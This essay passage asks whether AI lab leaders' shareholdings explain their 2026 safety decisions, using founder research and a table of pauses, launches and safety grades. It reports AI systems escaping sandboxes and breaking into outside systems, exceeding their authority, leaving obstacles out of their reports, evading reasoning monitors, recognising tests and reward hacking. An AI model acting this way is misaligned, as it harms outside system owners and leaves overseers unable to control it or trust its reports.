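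In May Liang repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI, and in June he decided to lead a funding round himself, which helped him keep control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). An owner who wanted cash would have been more likely to sell shares than to buy them. With two-thirds of the company, he can probably ignore impatient investors for now, but DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027, which would make it easier for him to sell his shares.

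Liang Wenfeng's new shareholders include the technology group Tencent, the chipmaker SMIC, and the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. They can't outvote him, but a Chinese founder may find it hard to refuse a request from the state, regardless of how many shares its companies hold.

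## What research on other founders says about money, control and caution

Sutskever turned down a takeover and Liang led his own company's funding round, but a few cases can't show how often founders put control ahead of money. Researchers have studied thousands of founders and chief executives in other industries, but they mostly measured company valuations, pay or survival, not how much danger a leader was willing to impose on other people. Their results are therefore more useful for understanding motives than safety.

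### What founders seem to pay for control

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups that answered an annual pay survey between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company a control score from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. He then compared the score with the company's value at its latest funding round. The median company was about six years old, had 26 employees and had raised $7 million.

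Companies with more founder control were worth less. Each extra point of control went with a value about 15–18% lower. Wasserman puts the difference at 17.1–22.0%, but his coefficients imply that this is the gain from giving up a point. The difference was clear only in companies at least three years old. It was about the same in industries that need a lot of capital and those that need little.

This fits the idea that founders give something up to keep control. A start-up needs money, contacts and experienced staff, and the people who can supply them often want board seats and a say in who runs the company. A founder who refuses these terms keeps the top job but has fewer resources to build the company.

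Lew Cirne, one of Wasserman's examples, gave up control of one company and kept control of the next. He founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board later replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that had cost him his job. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept both the board and the top job. He may have learned that he cared more about control than money, or the first sale may have made him rich enough to put control first.

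The correlation has other possible explanations. Investors look for promising companies and then demand board seats, so founders may lose control because their companies are succeeding. Founders who can't find investors keep control by default. Wasserman partly addressed this by comparing companies with themselves at different times, which he could do for the 49% that answered the survey more than once. This accounts for fixed differences, such as a founder's talent, but not for changes, such as a product that suddenly sells well. Investors may also pay less for a company whose founder they can't dismiss, even if the founder runs it well. Damodaran wanted a discount on Anthropic's shares for much the same reason.

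A lower company value also doesn't prove that the founder is poorer, because Wasserman didn't measure what founders' own stakes were worth. Suppose a founder owns half of a company worth $20 million. Giving up a point of control raises its value by 17% to $23.4 million, but issuing shares to newcomers cuts her stake to 40%. Her stake falls in value from $10 million to about $9.4 million, so she would do better to keep control even if she cared only about money. She gains financially from sharing control only if she still owns more than about 43% of the company afterwards.

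Wasserman argues that a founder who refuses outside investors' money and stays in charge may run a safer business, but he doesn't test this. His reasoning is that investors may press a start-up to "swing for the fences", which raises the chance that it fails completely. He means safer from bankruptcy, though, and a founder could avoid that risk while selling a product that is dangerous to other people.

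### Lower pay for independence and status

Many people earn less by working for themselves. Hamilton's *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000) compared the earnings of self-employed people and employees. Most self-employed people started on lower earnings, which then grew more slowly, and after ten years in business the median gap was 35%. Low ability didn't explain the gap, so Hamilton concluded that the non-financial benefits, such as being one's own boss, must be large.

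He inferred those benefits from the earnings gap and couldn't test for them directly. Self-employed people also underreport their income, though Wasserman notes that correcting for this narrows the gap without closing it.

Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen, in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002), similarly found that owners of private American businesses earned no more on average than investors in the stock market, even though the owners took more risk. They often put much of their wealth into a single company, which is much riskier than holding shares in many listed ones. Owners may have accepted these returns because they valued independence. But the researchers also suggested that owners might like a small chance of becoming very rich, or might overestimate their company's chances of survival, and neither is a non-financial motive.

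Later data undermined the finding. *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Kartashova, 2014) applied the same method to newer rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American household survey. In an earlier working paper, *The Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, Kartashova had reproduced the original result for 1989–1998, when listed shares did unusually well. But private businesses earned much more than listed shares between 1999 and 2007, and returns were closer again in 2008–2010. So in many years the average owner was well rewarded for the risk, and there was no financial sacrifice to explain.

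Hamilton's earnings gap may also exaggerate what people give up. Dillon and Stanton (2017) point out in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that people who try self-employment can return to a salaried job if it goes badly, which makes the attempt worth more over a lifetime than one year's earnings suggest. This option is a better explanation for why people start businesses than for why they are still running them on low pay ten years later.

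The self-employed are also a mixed group. 80,000 Hours' *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs* describes research that separates people who incorporate their businesses from those who don't. Those who incorporated did well on aptitude tests, earned more than similar workers in their previous jobs and were more likely to have broken rules as teenagers. People who had the most ability and had broken the most rules tended to gain the most financially from working for themselves. Lab founders are much more like the people who incorporated than like the median self-employed person, so Hamilton's 35% is a poor estimate of what they sacrificed.

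There is better evidence that executives accept less money in exchange for status. Focke, Maug and Niessen-Ruenzi (2016), in *The Impact of Firm Prestige on Executive Compensation*, found that chief executives earned 8% less on average at companies on Fortune's list of America's most admired firms. They checked this in several ways, including matching companies on the list with similar companies that weren't. Executives may expect to recover some of that 8%, because running a famous company can lead to better jobs later.

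### One-dollar salaries

Some chief executives go much further and give up almost their whole salary. *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2011) compares 50 genuine cases at large American companies between 1992 and 2005 with 246 companies in the same industries.

The median one-dollar executive gave up about $610,000 a year in salary, and most gave up their bonus too. But 70% received share options, often explicitly to replace the lost cash. Their total pay, including stock and options, was about the same as other chief executives' after adjusting for features such as company size. They also owned 10% of their companies on average, compared with 3% in the comparison group. With a 10% stake, an executive's wealth changes about thirty times as much for each dollar change in the company's value as Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives.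 About 30% of the one-dollar executives were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, compared with less than 5% of the others.

Loureiro and colleagues conclude that powerful executives use the token salary as camouflage, to avoid public anger over their other benefits. In support, they found that only 34% of the companies paying a one-dollar salary had a fully independent committee setting executives' pay, compared with 67% of the others. But a very rich person who owns a tenth of a company may not care about a salary, and the figures on wealth fit that explanation equally well.

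The theory is also hard to disprove, because it covers generosity as well as greed. In 1998 Roger Enrico, the head of PepsiCo, asked the company to cut his $900,000 salary to $1 and consider spending the savings on front-line employees. The board approved about $1 million a year in scholarships for those employees' children. The researchers cite this as an example of a personal agenda that may not serve shareholders. They may be right about shareholders, but Enrico's request is weak evidence that he was hiding something.

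Other researchers take a more favorable view of one-dollar salaries. Hamm, Jung and Wang (2015), in *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, studied 93 chief executives between 1993 and 2011. In companies in crisis, the pay cut looked like a gesture of sacrifice, while in growing companies it signaled that the chief executive expected good results. Their sample period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when the heads of the three big American carmakers promised to work for a dollar, so it may contain more real sacrifices. Danielova and Liao, in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, found that share prices rose when the announcement suggested that the executive's interests would match shareholders'.

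Investors who welcomed these announcements may have been too hopeful. In a later article, *One dollar CEOs* (2019), Loureiro and colleagues found that companies whose chief executives cut their salaries to one dollar had lower stock returns than their peers afterward, and that these chief executives earned more in total. Returns were especially poor where the chief executive was overconfident.

To measure overconfidence, the researchers searched more than a dozen news outlets for articles in which executives used words such as "confident" and "optimistic", or "cautious" words such as "conservative" and "steady". In the 2011 paper, the one-dollar executives sounded more confident than the others. This measure is rough, since an optimistic executive may be right and most executives try to sound confident to reporters. But together with the poor returns, the finding suggests that some of them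 gave up guaranteed pay because they overrated their own ability. If so, willingness to gamble one's own pay isn't evidence of good judgment about risk.

### Owners who cannot keep the profits

All the people in these studies could still get richer from their companies, but many large Danish companies belong to industrial foundations, which can't. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business and whose most important goal is to preserve it. According to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*, they hold controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk.

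A founder who sets up an industrial foundation irrevocably transfers the company's shares to it. The foundation has no owners or members, and it can earn profits but distribute them only to charity, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023). The founder's personal finances are therefore separate from the company's. The founding family can still sit on the foundation's board, but the founder's heirs can't sell the company and keep the money.

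In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners. Foundations kept their companies longer than other controlling shareholders did. Foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

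The researchers think foundations are patient because nobody can demand dividends for personal use and their charters commit them to the company. But a founder who gives a company to a foundation probably cared about its survival already, and may have run it cautiously for decades before the gift. A profitable company with few debts is also easier to give away. The foundation may mostly preserve caution the founder already had. A company that rarely replaces its managers may also be either loyal to good ones or slow to dismiss bad ones.

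Nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped fund the research, as Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 correction. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, but the funders had an interest in a favourable result.

### Which results could apply to AI labs

The wish for status and independence probably carries over to AI labs, because people in very different jobs have it and because another billion dollars buys a lab leader very little. The size of the effect is less certain. An executive who accepts 8% less pay to run an admired company might not give up $1.5 billion, which is what a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Brockman. The wish for status also may not make leaders more cautious, because a leader who cares about admiration will hate to fall behind if people most admire the lab with the best model.

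Wasserman's trade-off between money and control describes OpenAI in 2017 well, when the other founders lost their largest donor by refusing to give Musk control. It is a poor description of the labs in 2026, because SpaceX and Anthropic have raised enormous sums while their founders kept most of the votes, in Anthropic's case through Founder LLC. When investors compete to buy shares, founders don't have to choose between money and control, so we can infer little from their control about how much money they would give up for it. They might have to choose again if money for AI became scarce.

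The lesson for any lab from the research on one-dollar salaries is to count everything a leader owns before calling a low salary a sacrifice. Zuckerberg takes $1 a year and no new shares, but he already owns more than an eighth of Meta. Altman's small salary is more unusual, because he has no direct equity in OpenAI to make up for it. Loureiro and colleagues excluded 21 chief executives who drew a salary from somewhere else, so their sample is a poor guide to a leader whose main financial interests lie outside the company he runs.

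Overconfidence could matter more at AI labs than elsewhere, because their leaders have to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. In the earlier example, a delay costing $50 billion paid off for the company if the chance of an accident was 10%, but not if it was 5%. An overconfident leader who mistakes a 10% chance for a 5% one will refuse the delay even if she owns the whole company and never plans to sell, so a longer pay horizon would not correct her mistake.

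The Danish results depend on conditions that the labs mostly lack. OpenAI's nonprofit comes closest to meeting them, since it controls the company and owns a large stake that no individual can keep, but Brockman and many employees also own shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the profits, which belong to shareholders, including the founders. Foundation-owned companies also have little debt, which makes it easier for them to wait, whereas Anthropic's spending commitments could make a long delay unaffordable.

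Even a lab that copied the Danish model exactly might not be safe. Its foundation would have good reason to prevent an accident that could destroy the company. But if the safest choice were to close the lab, the foundation would have to abandon its main purpose.

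## Whether leaders' stakes match their safety decisions in 2025 and 2026

The decisions of AI lab leaders might show how they weigh danger, which research on founders in other industries can't. During 2026 the labs dropped old safety promises, paused training, held back models and disagreed about when to list on the stock market. Their leaders' stakes ranged from none for Altman to roughly 42% of SpaceX for Musk. If personal wealth matters a great deal, it should have affected which leaders held back and when.

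### What each motive predicts

If money drives safety decisions, leaders with less at stake should be more cautious, and any leader should become less cautious as a share sale approaches. But a leader about to sell also wants to avoid worrying buyers, so she would take great care to prevent a public accident while neglecting safety work that nobody notices, such as research on dangers several years away. A visible pause shortly before a listing is therefore weak evidence against money as a motive.

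A leader who cares about legacy fears a disaster but also wants to be first, so she might pause after a near miss and restart as soon as she decently could. Almost any mix of pauses and launches would fit this, so legacy is the hardest motive to test.

We would expect a leader who wants power to resist limits set by outsiders, though she may slow down willingly when the choice is her own. Testing this requires looking at who can stop her as well as how often she stops.

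If a leader is motivated by ideology and believes a rival would do worse, we would expect them to race, and to slow down only if their rivals do too.

### The main decisions of 2026

The costs in the table are rough, and the stakes are those given earlier for each leader.

| Date | Decision | Leader's stake | Cost to the lab | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Amodei, 2% or less | None at the time | A pause should depend on how close rivals are |
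| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Altman, none | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Amodei, 2% or less | Several weeks for part of its training | Better alignment and security |
| 11 September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | None | Later access to public investors | A bad moment, given AI safety |
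| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and invites evaluators in | 2% or less | Little, unless rivals join | Safety work needs time to catch up |
| By mid-September | Meta delays its Muse model | Zuckerberg, about 13.5% | Unknown | Safety and security |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Altman, none | 11 days | An agent reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Altman, none | Two to seven weeks | The model exceeded its authority |
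| 19 November | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq | Amodei, about 1.3% | None; it raised $107 billion | Money for computing power |

OpenAI's record only partly supports the idea that leaders with smaller financial stakes are more cautious. Its chief executive owns no shares, and the company stopped or delayed something four times. But it also had the most embarrassing accidents to respond to, and the details of each decision make the pattern less clear.

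### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise to stop development if it lacked them, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

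This happened nine months before the founders first sold shares to the public, as the money explanation would predict. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Altman had no shares, Hassabis probably had a tiny part of Alphabet, and Zuckerberg had more than an eighth of Meta. Differences in what their leaders owned don't easily explain the same retreat at all four labs.

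Competition explains it more easily. A promise to stop alone puts little at risk when a lab is far ahead, but a lot once several rivals could take its customers within months. All four labs faced that change at about the same time. They also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026, again regardless of how much equity their leaders held.

Personal wealth could still have made it easier for Anthropic to retreat from its promise. Its founders might have kept the promise longer if they had owned no equity, but OpenAI's example gives little reason to think so.

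### Amodei's offer to slow down together

Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Anthropic also committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, a commitment it made alone.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this would expect to lose a lot by stopping first.

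A leader motivated by ideology would make this kind of conditional offer, but money could also partly explain it. Suppose a two-month pause would cost Anthropic 10% of its value if it stopped alone, because customers would leave, but only 2% if every lab stopped. Amodei's $19.7 billion in shares would lose about $2 billion in the first case and $400 million in the second. If he cared only about his shares, he would much prefer a joint pause to pausing alone, but he would prefer no pause at all. The essay is therefore slight evidence against money being his only motive, unless he expected an accident or a harsh law to cost him more than the pause would.

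Amodei's acceptance of more scrutiny from evaluators is weak evidence against power as his motive, because someone who wanted complete freedom would not invite outsiders to look around every day. But a lab can give evaluators the same access as employees without letting them veto a launch, and Amodei left the final decision with Anthropic.

*Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". He told Fortune that the leading labs might be close to a pact. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models while they talked. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic's range included Claude Fable 5.2 by December. These launches may mean that each lab would slow down only if the other did, or that neither had much interest in slowing down.

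### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a sealed software environment for testing, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safety guardrails for the test. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also taken unauthorised actions on outside systems, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

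Two labs whose chief executives had very different equity stakes made similar decisions to pause within weeks of each other. The pauses differed in scope, and outsiders don't know how much either one delayed a product, so ranking them would be unwise.

OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July.

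When OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, it said it would train its most capable models without internet access for the time being. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them some connection. This restriction may prove more important than the 11-day pause, because the lab gives up some convenience for as long as the rule lasts.

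In late September OpenAI also dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. This decision looks the most like a sacrifice, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests and rivals were still releasing models.

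However, OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to fix these faults even if it didn't care about catastrophe, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the earlier model would have appeared.

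The replacement was not safer in every respect. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was the first model the company had released externally at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. On most other alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. thezvi credits the company for publishing the bad results but doubts that the monitoring would be good enough when it mattered most.

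It is hard to attribute these decisions to Altman's lack of shares, because Brockman has a stake worth around $30 billion and OpenAI paused under both of them. Brockman may have argued against pausing, or he may have thought a second break-in would cost him more than losing a few weeks of training. The delays did not visibly hurt shareholders either. By November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its previous round. The valuation might have risen further without the pauses, but owners who had feared a large loss would have been relieved.

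### Two answers to the stock market

Altman and Amodei agreed about pacing AI but differed on going public. Altman, who has no shares to sell, told Fortune on 11 September that it was a bad moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". Anthropic, whose founders do have shares, listed ten weeks later. Of the comparisons in 2026, this one best fits the explanation that leaders' financial stakes drive their decisions.

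But OpenAI had reasons to wait that had little to do with safety. Ma notes that the New York Times reported in June that the company was already leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then fallen sharply. Global markets were unsettled in June and still were in September. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but the delay was already likely before the Hugging Face break-in, so safety can't fully explain it.

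Delaying a listing also doesn't by itself slow a model's release, though it could help indirectly if public shareholders would have pushed for faster launches. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, which was why it had put up with its complicated structure. According to Dina, he said in the Vanity Fair interview that OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could. Asked what would happen if the share price fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he said, "Then it falls." He'll be able to prove he means this only after a listing, when a fall in the price would hurt his employees and investors.

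If money drove safety decisions at Anthropic, its leaders should have become less cautious as the listing approached. Amodei's public warning in September went against that prediction, but the prospectus is closer to it. In thezvi's view, the prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. The company did warn investors that AI could behave unpredictably and develop faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei wrote his essay for the public, while lawyers write a prospectus for potential investors, so some difference in tone would be normal even if his views hadn't changed.

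The founders also had little to gain personally from the exact date, since they sold only 1.4% of their shares. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion in November. For a founder with a 1.3% stake, that was a drop of almost $12 billion on paper. A founder who mainly wanted a good price might have waited for a higher valuation.

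Anthropic itself could probably have waited to list too. Its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June would have covered the following year's computing bills, though only a fraction of its total commitments. Its leaders may have wanted the money while investors were still offering it, or wanted to list before OpenAI did. These business reasons would apply even to founders who had given away all their shares.

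Some critics of the listing accused Anthropic of seeking power rather than money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* quotes an open letter that called the company's plan a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. The accusation fits the fact that the founders hold a majority of the votes, though they could reply that they need a strong company to have any influence on how others behave.

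### Meta and xAI: large stakes, different records

Zuckerberg owns a far larger share of Meta than Amodei owns of Anthropic, so if financial stakes explain safety decisions, he should be less cautious. Yet he delayed a model, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Without knowing how long Meta waited or what it found, it is unclear whether this was a real sacrifice or an ordinary late launch.

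Zuckerberg's view of an industry-wide slowdown fits the desire for power fairly well, because he was willing to stop when he made the decision himself but unenthusiastic about a limit he would have to share with others. But Meta's position in the race offers a simpler commercial explanation. A slowdown would help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their lead, so a lab that is trying to catch up has more to lose from it, whoever owns the shares. Zuckerberg may also think the danger is smaller than Amodei does.

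Musk has the largest stake in dollars and almost complete control, and his lab, xAI, has a poor safety record. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it has no procedure linking them to release decisions, so it could release a model that crosses one without breaking its own rules.

More recent tests, published in December, measured only how the models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested for "reward hacking", in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 did this in 50.9% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's best-known models and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rate was even higher, at 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Hassabis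 has never owned more than a small part of Google. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon was then the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Since results varied this much within one company, its leader's shares can't explain much of the difference.

### Safety grades compared with stakes

The *AI Safety Index* allows a broader comparison because it grades every lab by the same method. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports the overall grades, which the table lists beside the leaders' stakes at about that time.

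| Lab | Grade | Leader | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Dario Amodei | 2% or less |
| OpenAI | C | Sam Altman | None |
| Google DeepMind | C | Demis Hassabis | Unknown, probably tiny |
| Meta | D+ | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% |
| xAI | F | Elon Musk | About 42% of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | F | Liang Wenfeng | 81.65% |

Labs whose leaders hold larger stakes tend to get worse grades. If Hassabis has a smaller percentage than Amodei, the rank correlation between a larger stake and a worse place in the index is 0.83, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Six labs placed in random order would match at least this closely about 3% of the time. Using Brockman's 3.5% instead of Altman's zero gives the same result.

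This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that small stakes make leaders careful, because a leader's percentage depends partly on the lab's history. Founders who raise huge sums from outsiders end up with small percentages, and the same sums pay for safety teams, outside testing and long reports. Anthropic and OpenAI raised outside money for years, while Liang could rely on his hedge fund. A leader who owns most of a lab also has fewer outsiders to satisfy, so the grades may reflect control rather than wealth. Ranking the leaders by the dollar value of their stakes lowers the correlation to about 0.66, mainly because Liang owns most of a much smaller company.

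Changes in the safety rankings over time are also evidence against the idea that leaders' stakes explain their safety decisions. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Zuckerberg's stake barely changed over that period, so something else must have moved Meta up, such as the fuller safety framework it published.

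The grades are also an imperfect measure of caution. Labs earn credit for publishing plans and test results, but a lab that writes careful documents may still launch recklessly. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, thinks voluntary promises can't make AI safe enough, and a panel of experts with other views might have weighed the same evidence differently. The labs' average scores are also closer than their letter grades suggest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports averages of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is worth 3.

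The differences between companies nearly disappear for the worst dangers. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for losing control of very powerful AI, and that grade was a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and every other company failed. If small stakes do make leaders more careful, they haven't made them careful enough to earn more than a D+.

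Anthropic earned a B for governance, but the experts based that grade on evidence from before the public learned that Founder LLC would hold a majority of the shareholder votes. A panel reviewing the company in December might give it a lower grade, or might decide that the founders' control protects safety from investors.

### Incidents and politics

The simplest explanation for the pauses in August and September is that the labs' models had broken into other people's systems. Almost any company would stop to find out what went wrong. The labs also risked lawsuits and losing business customers, who would probably not want an agent that attacked outsiders.

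We can therefore infer little about a leader's finances from a lab's pause after such an incident. Suppose a leader without shares would pause 90% of the time, and a leader with a large stake 80% of the time. If we initially thought the two kinds of leader equally likely, learning only that the lab had paused should raise our estimate of the chance that its leader had no shares from 50% to 53%. The pause rates are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most leaders would do the same thing.

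Political pressure arrived in the same weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO* describes alarm among both Democrats and Republicans after the incidents, and warnings from AI researchers. A lab that stops voluntarily and invites evaluators in may persuade politicians that they don't need a stricter law. That would help a leader who wanted to keep power, but an honest leader who feared disaster would act the same way and welcome the political help.

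These pressures also explain why four labs weakened their promises to pause in the first half of the year, yet at least two of them paused in the second half. Leaders' shares can't explain this change. Altman had no shares in either period. Amodei's stake was worth more in autumn than in February, and he was much closer to his first chance to sell on the stock market, so if his financial motive had any effect, it should have made him less cautious.

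### Other people's shares

A leader without shares still has to deal with shareholders. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, its shareholders would lose about $62 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Altman would lose nothing directly. But he needs investors for the next funding round, and pressure from employees and investors helped him get his job back after the board fired him in 2023.

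The November launch shows signs of this pressure. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was moving quickly in October to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, which gave it a strong reason to show them a successor. It then released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing may be a coincidence, since the model may simply have been ready. Altman had said in September that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, but it could still have felt pressure to raise money.

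Anthropic's successful listing probably made this worse for OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that it increased the pressure on OpenAI to list quickly too. Brockman thinks OpenAI could be ready in 2027. A listing would let employees and investors, including Brockman, sell their shares. If Altman delays a model in the months before a listing, he will be asking many of his colleagues to accept a personal financial risk that he doesn't share.

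Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders, but they can't make employees stay. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) predicts that the listing will create thousands of millionaires on paper. According to the German finance site finanzen.net, employees could sell some of their locked-up shares from the first day, but must wait until spring to sell most of the rest. Until then, they have a reason to dislike any decision that lowers the share price. Those who sell will then have less reason to object to a delay, but they will also find it easier to leave.

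Not all employees push for speed. Coxon's resignation did much to draw public attention to the fear of AI catastrophe, and a current Anthropic employee wrote on X that the chance of one within ten years was more than 10%. Researchers who believe this may press a leader to slow down even if slowing down could reduce the value of their own shares. How freely they can do so varies. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company in public.

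Outside pressure limits what leaders can do, but they still have considerable freedom to act on their own motives. At OpenAI they can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether a model is safe enough, and the institute recommends removing this power. At Google DeepMind it is unclear who could halt a launch if executives wanted to go ahead.

### Why the cases can't separate the motives

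A comparison of six or seven leaders would be hard to interpret even if each had made a dozen independent decisions. OpenAI made four of the nine decisions listed above, all within about six weeks, and one incident probably influenced several of them, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence for the money explanation.

The leaders also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their stakes. Musk has a huge stake, secure control, a rocket company and a lab that started later than its rivals. Amodei has a smaller stake, a giving pledge, a share in the founders' voting control and strong beliefs about the danger of AI. If Anthropic takes more care than xAI, any of these differences could be the cause, and there are far too few labs to tell which.

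Stated reasons are limited evidence of motive, because every leader in the table who delayed something cited safety or security, and none would have said that he was waiting for a better market or trying to avoid a new law. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial behavior or the laws they supported. Outsiders can partly check Altman's explanation for the delayed listing against a June report on the company's plans, but they have no such earlier record for most of the other decisions.

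A long, expensive delay that followed no public incident, at a lab whose rivals kept going, would be stronger evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI shelved it about a week after its agent had reached the internet, and replaced it within two months. Outsiders also hear mostly about decisions that labs choose to announce, so the table would omit a leader's unannounced decision to spend an extra month on testing, or to skip a test because a share sale was coming.
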